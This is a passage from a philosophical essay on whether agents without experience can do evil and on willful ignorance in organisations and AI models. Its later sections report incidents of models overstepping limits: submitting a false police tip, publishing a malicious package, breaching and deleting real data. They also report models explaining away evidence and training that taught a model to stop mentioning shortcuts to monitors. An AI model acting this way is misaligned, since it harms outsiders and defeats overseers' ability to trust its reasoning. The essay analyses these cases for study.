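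The definitions also give odd results for people. Floridi and Sanders classify evil as natural if it comes from a human being who is not responsible for it, so the deceived official's contribution to the killing is natural evil, like the damage from an earthquake. And if one violation of the threshold makes an agent evil, hardly any adult is good. These results are less strange if "evil" just means serious damage that somebody ought to prevent. Floridi and Sanders's vocabulary is useful for preventing such damage, because an engineer can decide to repair or switch off a dangerous program without first settling whether it has a mind. But evil in the narrow sense requires wrongdoing, and showing that a program caused a disaster doesn't show that it has done wrong.

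### What a zombie might not understand

Carissa Véliz argues that only beings with feelings can be moral agents. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she describes creatures that give to charity, keep promises and commit murder just as we do, but never feel guilt, sympathy or pain. She grants that we can imagine such creatures and that they could do great good and harm, but she thinks the idea that they would be moral agents is incoherent. She calls today's algorithms partial zombies because they do some of what people do and, in her view, we have too little evidence that they feel anything.

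Her main argument is that a being that feels nothing could not act for moral reasons, because nothing would matter to it. Suppose a man asks a zombie to stop standing on his foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to his reason, since it has never felt pain and doesn't know what he is talking about. When people consider an act, they imagine how it will feel to others and may flinch at the thought of an injury, which she compares to testing the act in an internal laboratory. A being without feelings could at most have a list of "values" with a number beside each.

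Véliz adds that algorithms can't question the purposes people give them. For example, some programs find customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for poor people who have clicked on payday loan ads. Such a program can't wonder whether it should prey on the vulnerable, and it can't resign. She also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with reasons. That is less obvious now that chatbots change their answers when users argue with them and refuse some requests on moral grounds. Véliz could reply that training produced these responses and that the chatbot doesn't care about the reasons it gives. But training and upbringing also shape which reasons move people, so she would still have to explain why only feeling turns a response into caring.

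She rejects Floridi and Sanders's distinction between the source of an evil and the person responsible for it. In her view, calling someone a moral agent means saying that we can praise or blame them for what they do. Otherwise we could not distinguish a moral agent from a storm. This is a fair objection to a definition that counts a program as a moral agent even if it understands nothing, but Semler's thesis leaves room for a being that understands enough to do wrong and yet is not fully responsible.

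Kenneth Himma also thinks responsibility presupposes consciousness. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, he says a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. The second capacity involves grasping basic moral principles, seeing which facts make them relevant and applying them to clear cases. Himma thinks both capacities depend on conscious experience, though he defines neither in terms of it. He also thinks praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel states such as pride and shame.

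László Bernáth develops this point about punishment in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* (2021). He takes the argument from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Holding someone responsible means regarding them as a fit target for blame and punishment, and nobody can punish a being that can't suffer. Bernáth imagines confronting a wrongdoer who agrees that she acted badly and promises to do better, but feels no shame or guilt. He thinks we would wonder whether there was any point in blaming her rather than just explaining what she had done wrong.

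Blame would therefore fail in one of its aims, but she could still deserve it. If the careerist admitted that he had sent a thousand people to their deaths and felt nothing about it, most people would think worse of him. On Talbert's view, blame is partly a protest, and the passengers' families could protest against what the careerist did even if he could never feel guilty. The argument from punishment is therefore weaker than Véliz's argument from understanding, which concerns the wrongdoer at the time of the act.

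### Building a moral agent piece by piece

Semler, whose thesis Véliz and Alison Hills supervised, takes the opposite view. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she asks us to imagine helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any ability except experience. She argues that the robot could have each of the four capacities that moral agency requires.

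The robot must be able to act intentionally, which on the standard view means that beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. These states needn't feel like anything. Someone who packs a passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but usually has no experience of believing it. Desires are a harder case because wanting something often involves a feeling. But a teacher who wants a marker to write on the board may feel no longing for it, and many philosophers define desire by how it combines with belief to produce action.

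The robot must also have moral concepts. Pain is the most difficult example, because part of the concept is knowing how pain feels. Semler points out that we use a different part of the concept when we think about other people's pain. The robot could know what causes pain, how it affects people's behaviour, that people in pain want it to stop, and that it is bad to inflict it. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

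Responding to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose a robot can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. It must notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the short route, and be able to change its plans for that reason. People often notice such harms through their feelings, but they can also learn about them from a description. Feelings can mislead people too, for instance when fear or self-interest makes it harder to do the right thing.

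Finally, the robot needs moral understanding, because someone could follow a rulebook perfectly without knowing why the rules are there. Semler uses Hills's account, in which a person who understands why an act is wrong can explain why in her own words, follow someone else's explanation and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. The robot could do all this. It could also work out what other people feel without sharing the feeling. Semler notes that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus.

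Véliz has a good reply to that last example. She says a moral agent must have felt some pain, but need not have felt every kind. Semler's examples all involve people who have some experience to draw on, and she admits she can't point to an existing being that understands morality without any. She cautiously concludes that anyone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness must explain what a small amount of feeling adds that knowledge about feelings cannot provide.

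One possible explanation is that suffering is bad because of how it feels. A being that has never felt anything would then not know the fact that makes torture wrong, and its ignorance would be factual rather than moral. This is plausible for cruelty but less so for killing. The zombie careerist doesn't know what fear feels like in a sealed freight car, but it knows that the passengers want to live, that they have plans and families, and that the guards will kill them. Those facts are most of what makes the signature wrong, and the careerist can understand them without knowing how fear feels.

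Véliz could still say that the zombie doesn't see why it matters that the passengers want to live. Semler answers that the robot can want other people to be well, and can act on that desire even when this sets back its other aims. We may hesitate to call this caring. But the conscious careerist has all the feelings Véliz requires, and they don't lead him to give any weight to the passengers' lives.

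None of this shows that present AI systems are moral agents. In her thesis, Semler argues that language models and systems trained by trial and error lack the mental states needed to act intentionally and have only a minimal grasp of morality. She finished it in January 2025, so her assessment of the technology may become outdated sooner than her argument about consciousness. Altehenger and co-authors are more willing to blame machines, arguing that the behaviour of some AI systems can express a quality of will, the concern or indifference by which Arpaly judges people. A system could then be blameworthy in the sense that its act reveals a fault in it. On Watson's distinction, discussed earlier in the case of Jojo, it might still be unfair or pointless to make demands of the system and expect it to answer for failing to meet them.

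### Calling machines responsible because it helps

Other philosophers have defended the responsibility of unconscious machines in a way that depends much less on what the machines can do. Bernáth calls their reasoning the Extension Argument and finds its full form in the work of Jaap Hage and Daniel Dennett. It has four premises:

1. No real difference between people and highly developed unconscious machines matters to moral responsibility.
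2. If there is no such difference, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by looking at the consequences.
3. It could turn out that holding such machines responsible has good consequences overall.
4. If holding a certain kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, then beings of that kind are responsible.

If the premises hold, unconscious machines could be responsible. Hage supports the first premise by arguing that science explains physical events by other physical events, which leaves conscious experience no causal role. If experience never affects how people act, it is hard to see why it should affect whether they are responsible. The reasoning about consequences comes from Dennett, who thinks we hold people responsible somewhat arbitrarily, because people who expect to be held responsible behave better.

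Bernáth objects that the premises undermine one another. Most people firmly believe that consciousness matters to responsibility, and accepting the first premise means giving up that belief because of science. But the second and fourth premises are also moral claims, and more people reject them. Someone who distrusts widely shared moral convictions has little reason to trust these. A defender could answer that moral convictions are generally reliable unless science refutes them. But then the evidence that experience has no effects would have to be extremely strong, and Bernáth thinks it is not. When he hits his finger with a hammer, the pain certainly seems to be one of the reasons he pulls his hand away.

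He adds that Hage's reasoning would show that experience doesn't exist, since physical explanations don't require it to exist any more than they require it to have effects. But if nobody ever felt pleasure or pain, it would be hard to say what made any consequence good or bad. He also doubts that anyone could find out whether blaming machines would have good results in the long run, when philosophers can't even agree whether blaming people does.

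The fourth premise seems to me the weakest of all in a simpler way: it confuses being responsible with being useful to blame.

Véliz warns that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people behind them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it doesn't show that a zombie could not be a moral agent. The effects of blaming someone don't determine whether they are guilty. A court might deter crime by hanging an innocent man whom everyone believes guilty, but that would not make him guilty. Blaming one wrongdoer also doesn't have to reduce the blame for another, since the guards' guilt does not lessen the careerist's.

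Bernáth suggests that those who think machines can be responsible should instead follow Strawson, who based responsibility on the attitudes people take towards one another. If people came to resent machines as they resent each other, machines might become responsible. Bernáth doubts even this, because people may be unable to resent something without regarding it as conscious. The proposal also makes responsibility depend too much on custom, since storms would not become responsible even if a village sincerely resented the weather.

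Semler argues that beliefs, desires and an understanding of reasons make someone a moral agent, and that a being could have them without experience. Bernáth's objections don't address this argument, because she doesn't claim that experience has no effects or that responsibility depends on the results of blaming. To answer her, he would have to rely on his other argument, that machines can follow moral rules but can't know why the rules are good, and the dispute would again be about whether understanding requires feeling.

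### Are obedient machines Eichmanns?

Payman Tajalli applies Arendt's idea to machines in *AI ethics and the banality of evil* (2021). Tajalli argues that AI systems built to follow a code of ethics or a moral theory "are Eichmanns destined to commit evil", because intelligence alone is not enough for ethical decisions. Tajalli says engineers should instead build systems that must think before they decide, and should aim to prevent wrong decisions rather than compute right ones.

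Arendt's account gives some basis for comparing Eichmann to a computer program. In her account, he was good at solving problems, took his idea of duty from other people and never examined it. A program that fills trains efficiently and checks each order against a list of approved rules does something similar. Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a mistaken idea of what ethics is.

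But on Formosa's reading, we can blame Eichmann because he was able to think and didn't. A program that can't examine its orders or consider them from a passenger's standpoint lacks that ability, so it isn't thoughtless in Arendt's sense. It may be closer than Eichmann was to the "nobody" she described.

The comparison with Eichmann is much better if a program can think but fails to do so. But such a program does more than follow a code, so Tajalli's description no longer fits. Semler's robot would be an example, since it can work out how the passengers see their situation. If it signed the order without doing so, it would be thoughtless whether or not it had experiences. Consciousness therefore matters to the comparison only if thinking requires it.

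Arendt describes thinking in *The Life of the Mind* as a silent dialogue with oneself, which leaves this question open. A program can criticise and revise its own answers, which resembles a dialogue, but someone who thinks a self must have experiences will say that the program has no self to converse with. On either view, step-by-step reasoning is not enough to count as thinking in Arendt's sense, because Eichmann could do that when he planned his transports.

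Tajalli is also too pessimistic about codes. Eichmann's code was dangerous because its content was whatever Hitler wanted. A program with a strict rule against sending people to their deaths would not have carried out the order, provided it had correct information about the camp, and the passengers would have been better off with it than with Eichmann. No list of rules covers every case, however, which makes errors likely but doesn't make evil inevitable. Véliz imagines a programmer who tries to prevent suffering by forbidding an algorithm to make people cry, and then has to add an exception for vaccinating children.

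Beatty's objection to Arendt, that a person could think hard and still do terrible things, also applies to the proposed remedy. A machine that examined all its rules might end up rejecting the good ones.

A discussion published by the Carnegie Council applies Arendt's phrase to people who accept what AI systems tell them without question, rather than to the systems themselves. This use is closer to what she meant. An official who approves whatever the dispatch program recommends can ask what the trains are for, and if he never does, he has the fault Arendt found in Eichmann.

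### Would it be evil?

A writer in Critical Muslim thinks it would be wrong to call it merely a bad outcome if artificial systems wiped out humanity, and asks whether we could call the systems evil. The essay proposes settling what evil is before asking whether the word can apply to something that isn't alive. That is the right order, because the size of a disaster doesn't determine whether its cause is evil. An asteroid could also wipe out humanity, and nobody would call it evil in the narrow sense.

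The theories of evil applied to the six officials can also be applied to an agent without experiences. The original works do not cover this case, so the answers below follow from the theories' definitions.

| Theory | Could an agent without experiences do evil? |
|---|---|
| McGinn: destroying the good as such | Yes, if it can recognise something as good |
| Steiner: pleasure in wrongdoing | No |
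| Calder: desire for harm, unworthy goal | Yes, if it can have desires |
| Garrard: silenced reasons | Only if it can respond to moral reasons at all |
| Kramer: sadism, heartlessness, recklessness | Not from sadism, but perhaps from recklessness |
| Card: foreseeable intolerable harm | Yes, if it can do wrong without an excuse |
| Russell: extreme culpable wrong | Only if it can be fully to blame |

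Only Steiner's theory rules out evil without consciousness by definition, because it requires pleasure, which is an experience. Garrard's theory requires that the reasons against an act be silent in the agent, which is possible only if the agent could have responded to them. Like a flood, the ministry's dispatch program gives the passengers' lives no weight, but it does not meet this condition because it could never have responded to such reasons.

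The zombie careerist is a harder case. If Semler is right, it understands what it is doing and why that is wrong, but does it anyway for a promotion. Every theory except Steiner's could then count its act as evil, though McGinn's could do so only through his amendment for people who tolerate the destruction of the good, because the zombie careerist doesn't aim at the deaths. If Véliz is right, it has no more done evil than a storm has, even though it answers questions exactly as the man it copies does. Semler's view is more convincing about killing, where a wrongdoer needs to know that people will die more than he needs to know how dying feels, but Véliz's is more convincing about torture.

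A being without feelings could not hate anyone in the ordinary sense or enjoy anyone's pain, so it could not do evil as the hater does. The careerist's evil requires only a goal, knowledge of the deaths and a willingness to disregard them. So if an agent without consciousness can do evil at all, its evil would most likely be banal.

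## Can an organisation or a machine be willfully ignorant, and who answers for the harm?

Suppose the transport ministry divides the incurious official's papers among three clerks. One sees that the trains come back empty, another sees how few beds the camp has, and the third sees that nobody has ordered food. None of them has much reason to suspect anything, and the trains still run. The ministry presumably has no experiences of its own, and no single member holds all the evidence. But people often say that an organisation knew something or chose not to know it, and courts sometimes punish companies for what they knew.

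### Adding up what the staff know

The best-known American ruling on what a company knows, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), concerned cash withdrawals. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their work, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that companies divide their work into small parts and shouldn't escape liability because no single employee understood the whole.

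Under this rule, a company could be found guilty even if everyone in it is innocent. The court limited that danger by separately requiring that the bank had acted willfully. The jury could infer willfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties, but not just by adding up facts. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the case was therefore about willful blindness, and that courts had misread it as a general rule about adding up knowledge.

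The rule also establishes less than it seems to. If we add up what the three clerks know, the ministry has all the facts that the incurious official had on his desk. But he never concluded from those facts that the passengers would die, so he didn't know it. The rule therefore gives the ministry only his state of mind, which is negligence at worst. It worked against the bank because hardly any inference was needed. Anyone who knew the reporting requirement and could add up the cheques knew that the bank had to file a report.

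Sarch offers a better account of how a company can be willfully ignorant. He argues that people can be to blame for keeping others ignorant as well as themselves. When employees culpably keep facts from colleagues, courts may treat the company as if it knew those facts. Ferzan, who reviewed his book, found this part carefully argued and particularly illuminating.

On Sarch's view, it matters why the ministry divided the papers. If a manager split them up because three clerks work faster than one, nobody has culpably kept information from anyone. If he suspected what the combined figures would show and wanted to stop anyone from combining them, the ministry is willfully ignorant, even though each clerk is innocent. Sarch's principle matters most when nobody in the organisation knows the truth, because if the manager knew it, a court could often attribute his knowledge to the ministry without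 any new principle.

### The Post Office and its software

The British Post Office is a harder case, because some of its staff probably knew that its accounting software was faulty, some should have known, and some may have avoided finding out. In 1999 it began equipping its branches with the software, called Horizon, which came from ICL, a company owned by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches liable for these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

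Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led the public inquiry. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, he dealt mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation, and reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make errors, but that in practice the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

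The phrase "knew or should have known" covers both the careerist and the incurious official. It is enough to show that the Post Office was at fault, but to show that anyone was willfully ignorant, we need evidence that they suspected the truth and avoided checking.

An internal report from August 2010 comes close. In it, Rod Ismay, a senior manager, set out reasons for trusting Horizon and considered whether to commission an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and that if people thought it doubted its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". Ismay told the inquiry that his superior had asked him for the reasons to be confident, and he may have believed them. But an organisation that was sure of its software would have had less to fear from a review. Ismay treated what a review might find as a reason not to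 commission one, which distinguishes willful ignorance from carelessness.

That autumn, Fujitsu and Post Office staff were already discussing a newly discovered fault that made some branches' accounts wrong. In their notes, they listed the possible effect on court cases as one of the risks. Soon afterwards a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, on Horizon evidence, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Nobody had told her lawyers about the fault. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it in writing after hearing of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems.

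If Clarke's information was right, somebody was keeping facts from colleagues and the courts, so Sarch's principle applies. Those who knew about the faults were guilty of something worse than ignorance. But the principle also covers the Post Office as a whole, including managers who sincerely believed Horizon was reliable because others had kept the evidence from them.

### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by an intricate system of offices in which no one can be held responsible, and called it "rule by Nobody". She argued that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to account for itself, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because no one is left who can be asked to answer for what it does.

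When sub-postmasters telephoned the helpline about unexplained shortfalls, staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. The helpline worker had not written the Horizon software, the investigator relied on its figures, and the prosecutor relied on the investigator. Each could honestly say that somebody else was responsible for making sure Horizon worked.

But someone had decided how to answer those calls and whether to commission a review. Arendt thought people could still be guilty under "rule by nobody", because a trial could treat each of them as a person rather than a cog. The inquiry similarly questioned managers, lawyers and engineers one at a time about what they had read and when.

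Collective knowledge is useful for making a company pay but risky as an account of who is to blame. A fine on the Bank of New England falls mainly on its shareholders. If a court stops at the fine, the employees who ignored the rule escape individual blame because they acted as part of an organisation, much as Eichmann hoped to.

### What would count as suspicion in a machine?

An organisation consists of people who can suspect things. If the ministry replaces its clerks with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, whether the model can suspect things depends on what its internal states do. In functional terms, a model suspects something if it has an internal state that represents the thing as possibly true and affects its behaviour roughly as a suspicion would affect a person's, whether or not the model feels uneasy.

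In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four requirements for saying that a language model believes something. The internal state that represents the belief must be accurate most of the time, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model does. The last requirement matters most for ignorance, because researchers may find information about a danger in a model that never uses it, just as the ministry's archive may contain reports that nobody has read.

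Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined intention for artificial agents in the same year. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer need to act as it does once that outcome was guaranteed by other means. The careerist would have no reason to sign the order if his promotion were guaranteed, but he would still have to sign it if only the deaths were. Under this definition, he intends the promotion but not the deaths.

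Researchers can apply this sort of test to a model by changing its situation and running it again, which nobody could do with Eichmann. The test could also help show whether a model meets the hardest condition of willful ignorance, that the agent avoids the truth because it does not want to know. A model might check a doubtful fact whenever the answer can't interfere with its task, but stop checking when the answer might force it to give up the task. That would be good evidence that it was avoiding the answer, whether or not it had any feelings about the answer.

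### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which the company's Claude models acted on real websites in ways they should not have. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set a Claude model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about a killing, which had a form for tips but no description of the killer. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description"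 near a street named on the page, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

Anthropic says the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company adds that its view may change. This explains what the model was probably aiming at, but not whether it registered that real detectives might read the form, which we would need to know to call it ignorant. Anthropic is more specific about a related test, in which Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude sometimes submitted them because it expected another confirmation page, which is an ordinary factual mistake.

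Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The term doesn't fit the police tip very well, since no restriction blocked the model. Nothing Anthropic has said about the case suggests that the model suspected the form might be live and avoided finding out. Willful ignorance requires such a suspicion, so at most the model resembles the incurious official.

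### Explaining the evidence away

There is much more evidence about three cases that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. In each, the company was testing a model's hacking skills by asking it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the set-up.

To solve its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The model spent many hours getting an account. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real company's database. Anthropic thinks all fifteen belonged to security firms that test whether new packages are dangerous.

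The model had something that functioned as a suspicion that the internet was real. Early on, it wrote that the protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It could also recognise evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said so about only 1 per cent.

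Mythos 5 could probably have checked, too. Another of the models, an internal research model with similar abilities, tested its surroundings, including by checking whether security certificates were genuine. Mythos 5 never did so systematically, and Anthropic calls the model's assessment negligent as well as biased.

It is harder to say why the model didn't check. Anthropic reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. With this evidence, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent. But it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the evidence. Because doubt made so little difference to its behaviour, the model looks indifferent, like the callous man who leaves the camp's reports unread because he would sign them whatever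 they contained.

Another experiment supports the opposite conclusion. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Knowing for certain would therefore have stopped the model, at least from attacking by that route, so like the avoider, it would have put its task at risk by finding out. But that doesn't prove that this is why the model didn't check.

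There also seems to be a simpler explanation, which is that the model carried on partly because it was already under way. When Anthropic reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since. People do this too, but we wouldn't call it willful ignorance unless they were also avoiding the truth.

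The internal research model did check, but it misread the results. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. Separate copies judged that 66 per cent of the same evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with about 31 per cent for the model itself. It then broke into outsiders' systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

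One result for this model comes close to the test of avoidance described above. The model couldn't finish the exercise because its original target had shut down. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of losing its target. The wish to finish, or whatever plays that role in a model, probably explains why it went looking for other targets. The result doesn't directly show that this wish also distorted how the model read the evidence.

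Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded users' data and deleted records, and almost never questioned whether it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

| Model | Did it register a suspicion? | Could it check? | Did it avoid checking? | Was that because of what it might learn? |
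|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, police tip | No sign of it | Unclear | No sign of it | No evidence |
| Opus 4.7, permission to attack | Hardly ever | Perhaps | It didn't check | No evidence |
| Internal research model | Yes | Yes | No, but misread the results | Possibly, in how it read them |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Probably | It never tested systematically | Unclear |

None of the four clearly meets every condition of willful ignorance. Mythos 5 comes closest, but it is more like a self-deceiver than the avoider, because it took in a lot of evidence and explained it away. It even treated the security firms' computers as part of the exercise.

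### Why the model's own account isn't enough

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not be an accurate record of what they believed. Anthropic relied on such text in July when it reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

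Anthropic had good reasons to change its mind. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain language. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things. But the model's written account can also mislead people and other programs. An automated monitor that looked for recklessness in the model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

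Google found that training can make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on the model. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

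In a similar run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably what made it stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But a model can evidently learn to stop writing about something it still does.

Written reasoning is therefore a bit like Speer's memoirs. It may be accurate and is often the best evidence available, but something other than the truth may have shaped it. A model that writes nothing about a danger may not have detected it, or may have learned not to mention it. To find out which, researchers have to change the evidence and see what the model does, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

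### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is not always fair to hold a machine's makers responsible for the harm it causes. They seem the natural people to hold responsible if a model's ignorance is this hard to establish and the model itself may not be something anyone can blame. But Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns can change the rules it follows after it leaves the factory, so its makers and operators may be unable to do either. He concluded that learning machines create a responsibility gap, where they cause harm that nobody can justly be blamed for.

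The developer in Matthias's argument does not know what the machine will do, but unlike the deceived official, he knows that he doesn't know. If he releases a machine that he cannot predict or control and that may hurt people, and the risk is unjustified, he is reckless.

He also doesn't have to predict the particular harm. Nobody at Anthropic could have guessed that a model would invent a witness to a murder in Philadelphia. But anyone who sends a program to random web pages and lets it submit forms can foresee that it will eventually send something false to someone who takes it seriously. Most people think this kind of foresight is enough for blame, just as a man who expected his dog to bite one person is still to blame if it bites another.

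A gap remains when developers have taken every reasonable precaution, the benefits justified the remaining risk, and the harm happens anyway. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody did for the shot in *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. People have always lived with accidents, so this isn't especially alarming. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no special gap for technology, since holding people responsible includes many practices besides blame. A company can owe its victims an explanation, compensation and a repair even if it did nothing wrong. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also in 2021, were less reassuring. They distinguished gaps in blame from gaps in people's ability to explain what a system did and in their willingness to prevent harm. A company may be able to pay for damage it can't explain, and then neither the victims nor the company will know how to prevent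 it from happening again.

Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, shares Véliz's worry that calling machines responsible lets the people behind them escape blame. Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) quotes the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, who calls this "moral outsourcing" and points out that nobody would speak of "my racist toaster". The comparison may understate what language models can do, but somebody still chose to give one access to a live police form.

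### What the developers didn't know

The distinctions that separate the six officials also apply to the people who build and use these systems. Anthropic might claim it was blamelessly ignorant of how Mythos 5 would reason. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. But it had already observed and published milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, so it knew of the general danger.

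The internet connection is harder to excuse. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the exercises online. The models ran for 10 to 34 hours with instructions to attack and without the usual safeguards. A careful person would have checked that the exercises were cut off from the internet. Nothing suggests that anyone suspected they weren't, so this looks like negligence, the same fault as the incurious official's but with far less at stake.

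The police tip involved two delays. Anthropic found it on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. According to Novaknown, the company had begun reviewing old tests in July and left those it considered lower-risk until last. That order was reasonable in itself, but it meant the tip was still undiscovered in August, when Anthropic's models submitted 19 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. Anthropic then waited until 7 October to notify the police, or 8 October by its own account, and said it had done so as soon as its technical review was complete. Whether or not that explanation is sound, ignorance can't excuse the second delay, because the company already knew about the tip. The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the overall delay unacceptable.

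None of this amounts to willful ignorance. After its first search missed some of the relevant records, Anthropic extended it to about 481 million transcripts. It also gave METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff. A company that didn't want to know would hardly have done that. A developer would be willfully ignorant if it suspected that its models had harmed someone and left the records unread because it would have to disclose whatever it found. That is the reasoning in Ismay's report, which concerned branch accounts rather than transcripts.

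A developer could also keep itself ignorant through training. Google accidentally penalised written reasoning and published the result. Now that the effect is public, a company that deliberately did the same to stop its models mentioning their shortcuts would be acting like the avoider when he told his secretary to file the reports unread. If managers hid safety test results from the colleagues who decide on releases, Sarch's principle would let a court treat the company as if it had known them.

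Users can be ignorant in the same ways. A ministry that tests a dispatch program carefully and buys it because of convincing but false assurances is like the deceived official. If its staff approve every recommendation without reading the on-screen warnings, they are as careless as the incurious official. An official who suspects that the program is doing something terrible and turns off the warnings to avoid reading them is like the avoider, and he can't shift the blame to the program.
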